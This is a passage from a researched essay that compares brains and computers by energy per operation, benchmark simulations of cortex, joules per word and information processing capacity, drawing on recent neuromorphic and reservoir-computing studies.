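Slow circuits can also use less energy per operation, because they can work at lower voltages. The brain's signals are about 70 millivolts, while Cannell takes 1 volt as typical for a chip. Because energy scales with the square of the voltage, charging the same wire to 70 millivolts would take about 200 times less energy. A slow circuit can also raise the voltage gradually, which wastes less energy than switching it on at once. According to Carlsmith, the researcher Michael Frank sees the trade-off between speed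 and energy loss as reversible computing's biggest current challenge.

The brain therefore uses less energy per operation partly because it is slow. Engineers could save some energy per operation by running chips more slowly, but a slower chip does less work for its price. Transistors also leak current even when they aren't switching, so a slower chip loses more energy to leakage per operation. The brain's low voltage doesn't fully explain its slowness. Cannell estimates that a chip at the same voltage could still run at megahertz speeds, a thousand times faster than neurons.

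Cannell's explanation is that a fixed power budget can support either a small, fast memory or a large, slow one, and that the large one is more useful for learning. The brain, with its many rarely used synapses, looks like a large, slow memory.

### Precision and energy

Precision is expensive for any device that represents numbers by amounts of something, such as charged particles crossing a membrane. If a signal consists of N particles that arrive at random, its typical error is about √N, so the relative error is 1/√N. Halving the error, which adds one bit of precision, takes four times as many particles and about four times the energy:

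energy ∝ 4^bits

For 8 bits, this gives 4^8, or about 65,000 particles, close to Cannell's 100,000. For 4.7 bits, the usual estimate of how much information a synapse's size can store, it gives about 700. If 4.7 bits is the right precision, Cannell's minimum energy for the synapses falls about a hundredfold, and the energy the brain's synapses use no longer looks close to the minimum. Cannell replies that synapses vary in precision, and that the most precise ones would account for most of the energy even if they were few.

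Energy use rises more slowly with precision in digital circuits than in analog ones. Going from 4 to 8 bits multiplies the number of erasures in a digital multiplier by 4, according to the 8n² rule, but multiplies the energy needed for an analog signal by 256. However, analog multipliers are much simpler. Carlsmith cites an estimate of 4 to 8 transistors for an analog multiplier and 3,000 for an 8-bit digital one. Cannell estimates that digital multipliers become more energy-efficient than analog ones at around 8 bits.

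If energy is scarce, brains should use imprecise synapses, and they do. Each time a synapse fails to release its chemicals, it saves the energy that the release and the resulting current in the receiving cell would have used. *Energy efficiency and coding of neural network* lists the way synapses release their chemicals among the strategies nervous systems use to save energy. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* derives the number of synaptic transmissions needed to make a neuron fire in two ways, one of them by maximising bits per joule, and gets 2,000 and 2,500. The close match suggests that energy has shaped how neurons combine their inputs. This evidence is indirect, because it doesn't show how much more precise a given synapse would be if it had more energy.

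A brain loses its energy advantage when it needs a precise reading from one connection. Reading an unreliable synapse to 4.7-bit precision takes 581 spikes at 29 to 286 femtojoules each, or 17 to 170 picojoules in total. An H100 at its peak uses 0.7 picojoules for an 8-bit multiply-accumulate. A brain can avoid most of its energy use here by averaging over many synapses at once, if the task needs only their total.

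## What do we learn when different machines do the same job?

Comparing energy per operation requires deciding how many FLOP a spike is worth, and reasonable answers differ by a factor of a hundred. When two machines do the same job, we can avoid this conversion by measuring the time and energy each one uses, whether they compute with spikes, currents or multiplications.

But the choice of job can settle the result in advance. Long multiplication favours a computer, as the last section's example showed, and a brain has the advantage if the job is to simulate brain tissue. The result also depends on how good the work has to be, because a machine can save time and energy by doing a job badly. It also partly reflects the programmers' skill, because few machines run a new job well at the first attempt.

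### Simulating a piece of cortex

Builders of neuromorphic machines often compare them by running the cortical microcircuit, a simulation designed by Potjans and Diesmann. It models the cortex beneath one square millimetre of the brain's surface, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. Each neuron is little more than a voltage that drifts back towards its resting value between incoming spikes. The program connects the neurons at random, with probabilities based mainly on measurements in rats and cats, and advances time in steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

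The neurons average 3.2 spikes per second and have 3,880 outgoing synapses each, so one second of brain time involves

77,169 × 3.2 × 3,880 = about 960 million synaptic events

where an event is the same thing as a synaptic operation. The model has as many synapses per neuron as real cortex, so nobody has to guess how a thinned-out version would scale up. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) adds that larger networks are less densely connected, which makes them easier to simulate for their size.

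*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collects the published results up to 2023. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) adds a 2024 result and its own. In the table, a speed of 1 means simulating a second of brain activity takes a second. CPUs are ordinary processors, and FPGAs are chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. SpiNNaker is a machine made of many small, low-power processors, and the IPU is an AI chip from the company Graphcore.

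| Year | Hardware | Speed | Energy per synaptic event (nJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | CPU, 12 nodes | 0.41 | 9,941 |
| 2018 | CPU, 3 nodes | 0.22 | 5,816 |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 0.05 | 4,400 |
| 2018 | GPU, Tesla V100 | 0.54 | 470 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1.0 | 601 |
| 2021 | GPU, RTX 2080 Ti | 0.95 | 250 |
| 2022 | CPU, 2 nodes | 1.9 | 480 |
| 2022 | CPU, 1 node | 1.5 | 330 |
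| 2022 | FPGA, 345 nodes | 4.0 | 284 |
| 2023 | GPU, RTX 4090 | 3.7 | 74 |
| 2023 | FPGA, 35 boards | 20 | 48 |
| 2024 | FPGA, 1 chip | 1.3 | 21 |
| 2026 | IPU, 4 chips | 22.7 | 13 |

The 2026 run was 42 times faster than the fastest 2018 run and used 1/36 as much energy per event. The energy figures are less comparable than the speeds because Schöfmann and colleagues measured only the power of the IPUs, while the figure for the 35 FPGA boards includes external memory and other parts of the boards. This difference accounts for part of the IPUs' 3.6-fold energy advantage over those boards.

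The SpiNNaker results show that inefficient software can make a machine look much less capable than it is. In 2018 the machine ran the model 20 times slower than real time because the program divided the neurons among its processors badly. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) reported running the model in real time on twice as many boards with the same type of chip. Energy per event fell to about a seventh of its 2018 level.

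### Why peak rates don't predict the results

The simulation needs very little arithmetic, because delivering a synaptic event mostly means looking up a synapse and adding its weight to a total. At 22.7 times real time, the four IPUs handle about 22 billion of these events per second. Their 5,888 cores each run 1.85 billion clock cycles per second, which works out to about 500 core cycles per event.

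Much of the remaining time goes on finding data, moving it between cores and waiting. Schöfmann and colleagues calculated that a thread (one of six programs sharing a core) updates an average of 2.7 synapses per step, but the busiest updates about 18, and all the others have to wait for it. When they used eight IPUs instead of four, the peak rate doubled but the speed fell from 22.7 to 15.6 times real time, because the spikes had further to travel.

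The same launch delays that slow down language models also limit GPUs. One GPU program starts four kernels at each step, and each launch takes at least 2.5 microseconds. The launches therefore take at least 10 microseconds for a step that represents 100 microseconds, so this program can't run faster than about ten times real time on any GPU with the same delay, however fast that GPU does arithmetic.

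An analog machine avoids most of these steps. BrainScaleS-1, the predecessor of the last section's BrainScaleS-2, has a physical circuit for each neuron and runs 10,000 times faster than real time. Senk and colleagues put its energy use at 12 nanojoules per event, about the same as the IPUs'. BrainScaleS-2 had the worst energy per operation in the last section's table, so that measure can be a poor guide to how an analog design will perform on a job that suits it. But BrainScaleS-1 ran only a reduced version of the microcircuit. *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) claims a record for synaptic events per second in a network of the microcircuit's complexity, a weaker claim than a record on the microcircuit itself. The full version would need more than 2,000 BrainScaleS-2 chips, because each has only 131,072 synapses.

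### How good does the simulation have to be?

A run of the microcircuit passes if its neurons' firing rates, spike irregularity and correlations have the right statistics, even if it doesn't reproduce particular spikes.

This test has a loophole. The correlations stay the same if a programmer replaces all the synaptic weights in a population with their average, and a program can regenerate the connections whenever it needs them instead of storing them. Both tricks greatly reduce how much memory the machine has to read, which is the hard part of the job. But a machine that depended on them couldn't simulate learning, which changes individual weights. Senk and colleagues say the benchmark relies on researchers' good will not to use simulators that could never represent changing weights, and they ask anyone who does use one to declare it.

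The benchmark also leaves out the time it takes to build the network. On the IPUs, building the table that routes the spikes takes 130 seconds, while simulating ten seconds of brain time takes less than half a second. The simulation takes longer than building the table only if it covers more than about 49 minutes of brain time. Researchers who reuse the same network can save the table, so the building time matters most to those who keep changing the wiring.

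Real brain tissue uses far less energy than any of these machines. The last section's estimate of 29 to 286 femtojoules per synaptic operation is 46,000 to 450,000 times lower than the IPUs' 13 nanojoules. Yet the best chips at their peak rates used about as much energy per operation as the brain. The gap is much larger here partly because simulating brain tissue takes extra work that the tissue itself doesn't have to do. This comparison is a fair measure of how well a machine simulates neurons, but it doesn't show how much energy a machine would need to do the useful things neurons do.

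### Simulating whole brains

At 13 nanojoules per event, simulating all the spikes in a human brain would take 0.9 to 9 megawatts. Storing 10^14 synapses at 7 bytes each, the figure Schöfmann and colleagues used, would take 700 terabytes, which is the memory of nearly 800,000 IPUs with 0.9 gigabytes each. Memory becomes a problem long before arithmetic does, as in the earlier example with 350 GPUs.

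Zanichelli and colleagues also conclude that, for mammal brains, the main hardware limits are now memory capacity and the bandwidth of the links between chips. They cite an analysis that found memory bandwidth and communication delays were the main bottlenecks for every type of neuron model studied. The bandwidth of links between chips has fallen even further behind arithmetic than memory bandwidth has. It grows about 5-fold in ten years, while peak FLOP/s grows 243-fold. Memory capacity has lagged too. The supercomputer El Capitan has 42,400 times the peak rate of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

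The table shows how many Rubin GPUs it would take to simulate three brains in real time. The mouse and human requirements come from the web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. The fly's requirements are its 140,000 neurons multiplied by the typical requirements per neuron in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025), which are 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory and 1 to 10 million operations per second. The GPU counts are based on the chip's 288 gigabytes of memory and its peak 16-bit speed.

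| Brain | Memory | Arithmetic (FLOP/s) | GPUs needed for memory | GPUs needed for arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 0.1–14 GB | 10^11–10^12 | 1 | 1 |
| Mouse | 1–2 TB | 5–10 × 10^15 | 4–7 | 2–3 |
| Human | 1–3 PB | about 10^19 | 3,500–10,400 | 2,500 |

These are rough estimates for fairly simple neuron models without long-term learning. The full report gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the mouse, 50 to 100 times less than the web edition. The most likely explanation is that only the higher figure includes updates to synapses that receive no spikes. A mouse brain has about 2.2 × 10^11 synapses, and updating each of them every 0.1 milliseconds with 2 to 5 FLOP would take 4 to 11 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which matches the higher figure. Whether these updates are counted probably also explains most of the difference between the human figure of 10^19 and Carlsmith's 10^15. If the lower mouse figure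 is right, the arithmetic would use less than 3% of one GPU, but the model would still need at least four GPUs to fit in memory.

The table omits the links between chips because their load depends on the brain's wiring and on how programmers divide it among the chips. But these links can be the tightest limit. One team ran a simple model the size of a human brain on about 14,000 GPUs, which should be plenty by the table's figures if they were Rubins. According to Schons, the connections between the GPUs made the model run 120 times slower than real time.

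That run matched a human brain in size but not in what it could do. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the lack of data a more basic problem than hardware, since nobody has a wiring diagram of a human brain or recordings of all its neurons. Smaller brains allow a stricter test. A fruit fly model by Shiu and colleagues has more than 127,000 neurons, with connections taken from a real fly's brain, and the researchers adjusted only one number to fit. Its predictions about feeding and grooming agreed with 91% of 164 experimental results. We could compare two machines running this model by how much energy each needs to predict a fly's responses correctly, which is closer to a useful job than producing spikes with the right statistics.

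### A chip "478 times faster" than a GPU

In July 2026, news reports described a Chinese chip as up to 478 times faster than an NVIDIA A100. The chip can reconstruct complex brain surfaces in under half a second, according to *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, 2026). In its announcement, Peking University (2026) calls it the world's first chip to match the speed of the human brain.

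The paper behind the reports, *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026), describes hardware for neural dynamical systems, which combine an artificial neural network with equations for how something changes over time. The chip works out the folded surface of a person's cortex; it doesn't simulate a brain. A program starts with a simple shape and deforms it in many small steps, with a neural network directing the movement. Steps that are too large produce the wrong surface, and steps that are too small make the calculation take too long, so the program keeps estimating its error and adjusting the step size.

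The chip does both parts of this in memory. Its cells work like those in the crossbars described earlier, and their conductance also drifts. Diao (2026) explains in the newspaper *China Science Daily* that the designers made this drift predictable and used it to search for the right step size, instead of running a loop of digital calculations.

One iteration takes 2.12 milliseconds. The comparison with the A100 covers the whole reconstruction and puts the chip at 50 to 478 times as fast. It is based on "hardware measurements and simulations", so the chip didn't physically perform everything being compared. The ratio also depends heavily on the test. If every reconstruction took the chip half a second, the A100 would take between 25 seconds and about 4 minutes.

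The job suits the chip but not the GPU. Each step depends on the one before, so a GPU working on a single surface can't spread the steps over its thousands of arithmetic units. It would probably do much better on a hundred scans at once. The A100 also dates from 2020, as NDTV Profit's *China Unveils Brain Chip Claimed To Be Up To 478x Faster* points out. Comparing the chip with other specialised hardware for the same kind of calculation is more informative. The chip was 4 to 36 times faster and used 12 to 25 times less power. That is impressive for a narrow job, but it gives no reason to expect a similar speed-up for language models, whose weights wouldn't fit on the chip.

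### Joules per word

People and chips both produce language well. Olin-Ammentorp's figure of 6 joules per word for a human speaker assumes 20 watts of power and 200 words per minute. Most people speak at between 100 and 300 words per minute, which gives 12 joules per word at the slowest rate and 4 at the fastest.

Language models use less energy per word than a human speaker only with batching. An H100 running a 70-billion-parameter model for one user can produce at most 48 tokens per second and draws about 350 watts. That is 7.3 joules per token, or 15 joules per word if a word takes two tokens, which is more than twice the human figure. Batching three users together reduces this to about 5 joules per word. The Rubin GPU in the earlier example, with its memory full of conversations, uses 0.5 joules per word, including its share of the whole site's power. These are best cases, because real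 chips often run well below the speed their bandwidth allows. Even so, a busy data centre should use much less energy per word than a human speaker.

Training adds to the energy per word. By the earlier estimate, training Llama 3 70B takes more than 4 million GPU-hours, which at 700 watts per GPU is about 3 gigawatt-hours, or 1.1 × 10^13 joules. The model would have to write 1.8 trillion words to bring the training energy down to 6 joules per word.

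People take a long time to train too. Olin-Ammentorp counts the energy of the whole body, about 100 watts, because people learn by moving around and using their senses. Over 25 years, that comes to 22 megawatt-hours. If the person then talks for two hours a day for 50 years, this training energy adds 180 joules to each word. The model's training energy per word falls below that after 61 billion words, which a full Rubin GPU could generate in about four months. It seems a little unfair to attribute all of a person's training energy to speech, but it is equally unfair to leave it out while counting the model's.

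The same difficulty comes up with everything else a brain does while a person is talking. Olin-Ammentorp counts all of it toward speech because a brain can't switch these processes off. By that reasoning, the hours of silence should count as well, which would raise the figure from 6 joules per word to 72 for someone who talks for two hours a day. Counting only the extra energy the brain uses during speech would probably give much less than 6 joules. The human figure therefore depends heavily on how much of the brain's energy use is counted toward speech.

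The calculation doesn't measure the quality of the words. A small model does better than a large one because it uses less energy per word, even if its answers are wrong. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. If a model uses 5,000 tokens of reasoning for a 100-word answer, the full Rubin GPU needs about 12 joules per word of the answer instead of 0.5. People also think before they speak, and the 6 joules doesn't include that energy. The comparison is good evidence that chips can now produce fluent text for less energy than a person uses to say it. To compare how people and models think, researchers would have to give both the same questions and measure all the energy each uses to reach a correct answer.

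### Ten bits per second

Counting words doesn't let us compare speech with playing a video game. The earlier figure of 10 bits per second for human behaviour (Zheng and Meister, 2025) avoids this problem because bits measure how many possibilities an action rules out. A Rubik's cube, for example, has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, so picking out one takes 65 bits, or 6.5 seconds at this rate. For speech at 200 words per minute, the rate works out at 3 bits per word. Such a low figure is plausible because much of what people say is easy to guess.

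A brain running on 20 watts uses 2 joules per bit of behaviour. The full Rubin GPU running a language model uses about 0.15 joules per bit, if the model's words also carry 3 bits each.

Critics reply that the estimate ignores sensory and internal processing. A driver on an empty motorway may barely move for an hour, and so produce hardly any bits, while the brain keeps track of the road, the mirrors and the speed. The driver's few small movements are correct only because of that processing. A transcript or a list of moves also leaves out the many fine muscle adjustments needed to control the body.

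The estimate of 10 bits per second can still stand as a description of behaviour, but the objection means it can't be used as a measure of the brain's computing capacity. A self-driving car's computer would score poorly on the same measure, because it may process gigabytes of video just to decide whether to brake. A system scores higher when its output is harder to predict, whereas much of what brains do is turn a lot of input into a simple, correct action.

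### Standard benchmarks

A single job can favour one design, so some researchers use sets of jobs. Jason Yik and many other researchers developed NeuroBench for neuromorphic computing, with separate tracks for algorithms and complete systems.

The algorithm track lets researchers test a network on any computer, including an ordinary GPU. Its jobs include learning new spoken keywords from a few examples, finding objects in recordings from cameras that register only changes, predicting a monkey's movements from its brain signals, and forecasting a chaotic curve. Researchers report the network's accuracy, its memory footprint, the share of its connections and activations that are zero, and the number of operations it needs.

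NeuroBench counts operations in a way that favours sparse networks. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs normally takes 4.2 million MACs. If only 5% of the inputs are non-zero, the effective count is 210,000. If the inputs are spikes, each operation is an addition, and NeuroBench lists additions separately from MACs. But a spiking network may need to run for 20 time steps to reach an answer, which brings the total back to 4.2 million. The count helps predict how a network might perform on a chip that skips zeros. On a GPU that processes the zeros, the sparse network could be slower than the dense one.

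The system track tests real hardware. Researchers measure how good the results are, how long the machine takes and how much energy it uses. The jobs include recognising a place from its background sounds and solving optimisation problems in which every variable is 0 or 1. The track measures the chip, network and software together, so a good result doesn't show which of them produced it. Testing this way also takes much more work, because somebody has to get each job running well on each machine.

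For language models, some researchers divide accuracy by power or energy, which is sometimes called "intelligence per watt". On a test with four options per question, a program that guesses at random gets 25% right using almost no energy, so it scores higher on this measure than every real model. Counting completed tasks per joule has a similar weakness, and also depends on task length and whether anyone can check the work along the way. In the example below, model A is more accurate and model B uses less energy. We assume that mistakes are independent, checking uses no energy, and a model that fails tries again.

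| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per step | 100 J | 10 J |
| Chance of getting a step right | 90% | 50% |
| Correct single steps per 1,000 J | 9 | 50 |
| Energy per completed ten-step task, checking every step | 1,100 J | 200 J |
| Energy per completed ten-step task, checking only at the end | 2,900 J | 102,000 J |

Model B looks more than five times as efficient as model A on single steps. But if the ten steps can be checked only at the end, model B gets them all right once in 1,024 attempts and uses 36 times as much energy as model A for each correct run. A benchmark of short questions would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order for anyone who wanted long tasks done unsupervised.

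The microcircuit benchmark avoids this problem by setting a required quality and comparing time and energy only among the runs that reach it. Benchmarks for AI models could do the same, for example by reporting the energy per task for every system that completes at least 90% of a set of realistic tasks. The ranking would still depend on the choice of tasks and the 90% threshold, but no system could improve its score by doing the job badly.

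## Can capacity be measured without deciding what counts as an operation?

Researchers can avoid choosing benchmark tasks by testing a system on every function of its inputs at once. They feed it a random signal, read some of its internal states, and work out which functions of past inputs they can recover from those states. They don't have to decide what counts as an operation, whether the system uses neurons, transistors or a laser beam.

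The idea comes from reservoir computing, in which engineers leave a complicated system (the reservoir) as it is and train only a weighted sum of its states. According to *OpenPRC* (2026), a reservoir's computing power depends on its ability to retain recent inputs for a while and combine them nonlinearly.

### Memory capacity

Herbert Jaeger proposed the first such measure in 2002. At each step t, the system receives a random number u(t) that is independent of all the earlier ones. For a delay of k steps, the researcher finds the weighted sum of the system's current states that comes closest to the old input, u(t − k). The score for that delay is the squared correlation between the two. It is 1 if a weighted sum reproduces the old input exactly and 0 if no weighted sum correlates with it. Memory capacity is the sum of the scores over all delays, and it can't exceed the number of states.

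Even this simple measure is easy to get wrong. An exact formula for linear networks often gives the number of neurons, but *Memory of Recurrent Networks* points out that many published measurements contradict it. Limited numerical precision is a likely cause. If the trace of an input halves at every step, after 53 steps it is about 10^16 times weaker, which is the limit of what a 64-bit floating-point number can resolve. A computer can't recover the memory beyond that point, even though in theory it is still there.

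### Information processing capacity

Memory capacity gives a system no credit for doing anything with its inputs. Information processing capacity does, because it also tests nonlinear functions. Serge Massar helped to devise it in 2012 and gives a short proof of its main result with a co-author (Ramachandran and Massar, *Information Processing Capacity of Stationary Physical Systems*, 2026). The capacity for a target function z is

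C(z) = 1 − (smallest mean squared error) ÷ (mean of z²)

where the error is the difference between z and the best weighted sum of the states. A perfect match scores 1. If the states are no help, the best the sum can do is to give zero every time, which makes the error equal to the mean of z² and the score 0.

The researcher then adds up the scores for a complete set of orthogonal functions. Two functions are orthogonal if their product averages zero over the random inputs, which keeps the researcher from counting the same ability twice. The set is complete if a weighted sum of its members can approximate any other function as closely as one likes.

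The total can't exceed the number of independent states, and an analogy with shadows shows why. If the sun is directly overhead and a cube with one-metre edges is held above the ground, the squared lengths of the shadows of the three edges that meet at one corner add up to 2, because the ground has two dimensions. Tilting the cube lengthens some of these shadows and shortens others, but the sum stays the same. Orthogonal functions are like the edges, though there are infinitely many of them, and the weighted sums of N independent states are like a ground with N dimensions. The capacity for each function is the squared length of its shadow, so the total is N.

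A system reaches this total if its states are noise-free and depend only on past inputs, with the effects of its starting condition fading over time. Every such system with 50 independent states therefore has a total capacity of 50, whatever it is made of. To learn more about the system, researchers have to look at how the total divides among the functions.

### An example with three states

Suppose each input u(t) is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a system has the states u(t), u(t−1) and u(t)u(t−1). The third state is +1 if the two latest inputs match and −1 if they differ, so it computes XOR, apart from a change of sign. The table compares this system with a delay line, which stores the last three inputs.

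| Target function | System with a product | Delay line |
|---|---|---|
| u(t) | 1 | 1 |
| u(t−1) | 1 | 1 |
| u(t−2) | 0 | 1 |
| u(t)u(t−1) | 1 | 0 |
| All other products of inputs | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 3 |
| Linear part | 2 | 3 |
| Nonlinear part | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 |

The product counts as a separate ability because it is orthogonal to both inputs. Multiplying it by u(t), for instance, gives u(t−1), which averages to zero. If the third state were u(t) + u(t−1) instead, the total would be only 2, since adding the other two states already gives that sum.

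Both systems score 3, but the delay line computes nothing new. No weighted sum of its states gives any information about XOR. It does better on AND, which is +1 only when both inputs are +1 and equals

(u(t) + u(t−1) + u(t)u(t−1) − 1) ÷ 2

Apart from the constant, this has three parts of equal size. The delay line can supply two of them, so it scores 2/3, while the other system scores 1.

Because the total is fixed, a system can gain nonlinear capacity only by giving up some of its linear memory. A linear system can't make this trade. *A hidden bottleneck in classical and quantum linear reservoir computing* (2026) adds that such a system can appear to have nonlinear capacity if an earlier stage has transformed its inputs. For example, if an engineer fed products of inputs into the delay line, it would score well on those products without computing them.

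Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, would not detect these differences. *Reconstructing the information processing capacity of physical systems from noisy observations* (Kotoku, Martínez-Peña and colleagues, 2026) compares a system that stores one noisy copy of its input with another that also stores the copy's square, cube and higher powers. The mutual information is the same for both, because anyone with the copy could calculate the powers. The second system has more information processing capacity, because a weighted sum can't calculate the powers from the copy alone.

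### Noise and repeated readings

Ramachandran and Massar prove that if noise affects even one state, the total capacity is below the number of states. The loss can be large if engineers can read the states only a limited number of times. In a quantum computer, each reading gives one of several outcomes at random, so engineers must repeat the run many times to estimate the probabilities.

Hu, Angelatos and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Sampling Noise in Physical Systems for Machine Learning Applications*, calculate how much capacity remains, which they call resolvable expressive capacity. For a system with K independent states,

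total = 1/(1 + β_1²/S) + 1/(1 + β_2²/S) + … + 1/(1 + β_K²/S)

where S is the number of readings. Each term belongs to one function from a special orthogonal set that Hu and colleagues work out for the system, and β² is the ratio of noise to signal for that function in a single reading. If three functions have ratios of 1, 10 and 100, ten readings give a total of 0.91 + 0.50 + 0.09 = 1.5. A thousand readings give 2.9.

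A system can have a high total without computing any function well. For quantum circuits that scramble their inputs thoroughly, the formula simplifies to K(S + 1)/(S + K), where K is the number of possible outcomes. Twenty qubits have about a million outcomes, so 1,000 readings give a total of about 1,000. That total is spread over about a million functions, and each except the constant function scores only about 0.001.

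Hu and colleagues also tested an IBM quantum processor with 64 possible outcomes and 16,384 readings per input. When the qubits interacted, 40 functions had more signal than noise, compared with 29 when they didn't. Most of the shortfall from 64 came from the limited number of readings, not from faults in the processor. A classifier that used roughly these cleaner functions did better on new data than one that used all 64, which fit the noise.

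A neuron that averages 0.7 spikes per second has about a 7% chance of spiking in any tenth of a second. To respond quickly, a brain therefore has to average over many neurons, as it does with unreliable synapses.

Noise can also change which functions a system computes. Kotoku and colleagues give the example of a single state equal to (5u³ − 3u)/2, where the input u is between −1 and 1. Without noise, the state scores 1 for this cubic function and 0 for u itself. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the input raises the score for u to 0.16, though the total falls to 0.17. The score for u rises because averaging the cubic function over the noise adds a term proportional to u.

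Engineers usually reduce noise by repeating a run and averaging the results. Kotoku and colleagues propose a way to estimate the noise-free capacity from noisy data alone. In simulations, their method was more accurate than averaging for the same total number of measurements.

### Measurements on physical devices

Ramachandran and Massar measured the capacity of a laser and an optical fibre. They encoded two or five random numbers in the spectrum of a laser pulse, sent it through the fibre, and measured the brightness of 71 narrow bands of the spectrum at the far end. With a constant added as an extra state, the maximum total capacity was 72. Because the fibre has no memory between pulses, they tested only functions of the current inputs.

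At low power, most of the capacity was for second-degree functions, such as the product of two inputs. These didn't need the fibre, because the detector measures the light's intensity, which is the square of its field. Raising the power or using 40 metres of fibre instead of 5 increased the total capacity and added functions of higher degree. Both increases came from the nonlinear response of glass to intense light, which Wright and colleagues also want to use in their trillion-parameter tube.

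Such measurements need a lot of data. If there are no more samples than states, a weighted sum can fit any target perfectly by chance, so every function scores 1. The error shrinks with more samples, but it always raises the score, so it accumulates when the scores are added together. With 72 states and 8,192 samples, a function with no real capacity scores about 72/8,192, or 0.009. Ramachandran and Massar tested 1,287 functions with five inputs, so chance alone could add about 11 to the total. They removed most of this error by setting very low scores to zero and extrapolating the rest from smaller samples. *Efficiently and Reliably Measuring Information Processing Capacity in Dynamical Systems via Kernels* (2026) offers another method.

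It is less clear how well the total predicts performance on real tasks. In the fibre experiment, accuracy at recognising handwritten digits rose with the total. When the task was to tell two interlocking spirals apart, at no power did the short fibre do much better than guessing. The long fibre reached about 70% accuracy, but only at powers high enough for functions of the sixth degree and above to appear. Hülser, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *Deriving task specific performance from the information processing capacity*, found that the total correlated poorly with performance on a set of standard tasks. Weighting each function by how much the task needed it gave much better predictions, which makes sense because a system could have a huge capacity for functions that a task never uses.

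Researchers have measured the computational capacity of unusual physical systems, including a pneumatic artificial muscle, which is a rubber tube that contracts when inflated. But the review *Quantum Reservoir Computing* (2026) warns against using such results to rank materials. Changing how often researchers read or reset the same system can move capacity between linear and nonlinear functions.

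### Measurements on living neurons

Ishida, Shiramatsu and colleagues, in *Quantification of information processing capacity in living brain as physical reservoir*, made these measurements in 15 anaesthetised rats. They played a click with 50% probability at each step and recorded from the auditory cortex with a grid of electrodes. The states were the spike counts at about 61 recording sites per rat.

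The cortex typically retained a trace of the last 10 to 15 steps. It also computed nonlinear functions up to the sixth degree, which combine six past inputs. Total capacity was highest when steps lasted 10 or 18 milliseconds. At 10 milliseconds, a memory of 10 to 15 steps covers 0.1 to 0.15 seconds. The individual capacities predicted performance on logic tasks, as the three-state example suggests. For XOR, only the capacity for the product of the two inputs mattered, while AND and OR also depended on the capacities for the separate inputs.

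The total was much smaller than in theoretical studies of artificial systems. Ishida and colleagues suggest several reasons. The cortex is active even without clicks, which acts like noise. The anaesthetic may have made neurons fire together, which would leave fewer independent states. The electrodes covered only part of the auditory system, and spike counts may miss information encoded in the timing of spikes. The low total may therefore be due more to how the experiment was done than to the brain's capacity.

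Neurons grown in a dish are easier to control. Tohoku University's *Artificially Cultured Brains Improve Processing of Time Series Data* (2023) describes short-term memory in cultured rat neurons. The newest experiments mostly report task performance rather than capacity. Tohoku University's *Living Brain Cells Enable Machine Learning Computations* (2026) reports that in March 2026 researchers trained the readout of a living network to produce complex signals. *Neuro‑Inspired Visual Pattern Recognition via Biological Reservoir Computing* (2026) uses cultured cortical neurons to recognise visual patterns. The European Space Agency has outlined a study that would measure the memory capacity of organoids, small three-dimensional clumps of living neurons.

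A single measurement may not stay accurate for long. *Reservoir computing in simulated neuronal cultures* (2026) points out that living networks keep changing their connections. The standard measure assumes that the system stays the same, but *A Unifying Framework for Information Processing in Stochastically Driven Dynamical Systems* (Kubota, Takahashi and Nakajima, 2019) extends it to systems whose behaviour changes over time.

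### How many patterns can a set of weights store?

A related approach counts the patterns that the readout can learn to sort. Consider a unit that multiplies N inputs by N weights and adds the results, giving +1 if the sum is positive and −1 otherwise. Someone presents it with P random patterns and tosses a coin to decide the correct answer for each. In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many of the 2^P possible sets of answers such a unit can produce:

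2 × [(P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1)]

where "a choose b" is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. A unit with three weights can produce all 8 sets of answers for three patterns, 14 of the 16 for four patterns, and 32 of the 64 for six. The share is always exactly half when there are twice as many patterns as weights. For large units, it drops sharply around that point. With 1,000 weights, the chance of success is about 99% for 1,900 patterns and 1.5% for 2,100. The capacity is therefore two patterns per weight.

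In 1988, Elizabeth Gardner used methods from statistical physics to extend this result to units that must get each answer right by some margin, so that small input errors don't change the answer. If the margin equals the typical size of the weighted sum, the capacity falls from 2 patterns per weight to about 0.52.

Since each answer is one bit, Cover's result is 2 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure for facts stored in language models is also 2 bits per parameter, but this is probably a coincidence, because their models have many layers and were trained in the ordinary way. Cover's calculation shows only that suitable weights exist, and a training method may not find them.

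The count applies to any system with readable states. A readout with 71 independent states could sort about 142 random patterns, whether the states came from a fibre or a piece of cortex. A neuron with 10,000 synapses could sort about 20,000 if it were a simple threshold unit, but the deep networks fitted to single neurons suggest that it is more complicated.

### Choices that affect the result

With these measures, researchers don't have to decide what counts as an operation, but they still have to decide what counts as a readable state. In the rat experiment, the total couldn't have exceeded about 61, because that was the number of recording sites. If neurons are packed as densely there as in the cortical microcircuit model, the tissue under those sites contained roughly 750,000 of them. Reading every neuron would raise the maximum to that number, and reading every synapse would raise it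 thousands of times further. Behavioural bits per second have a similar weakness, since they count only what an outside observer can see.

The score also depends on the inputs. A system whose only state is u(t)² scores 0 if the inputs are +1 and −1, because the state never changes. If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the same system scores 1. Random inputs are also not much like the sights and sounds a brain normally receives, which are full of patterns. A brain may be good at handling those patterns and bad at remembering random clicks.

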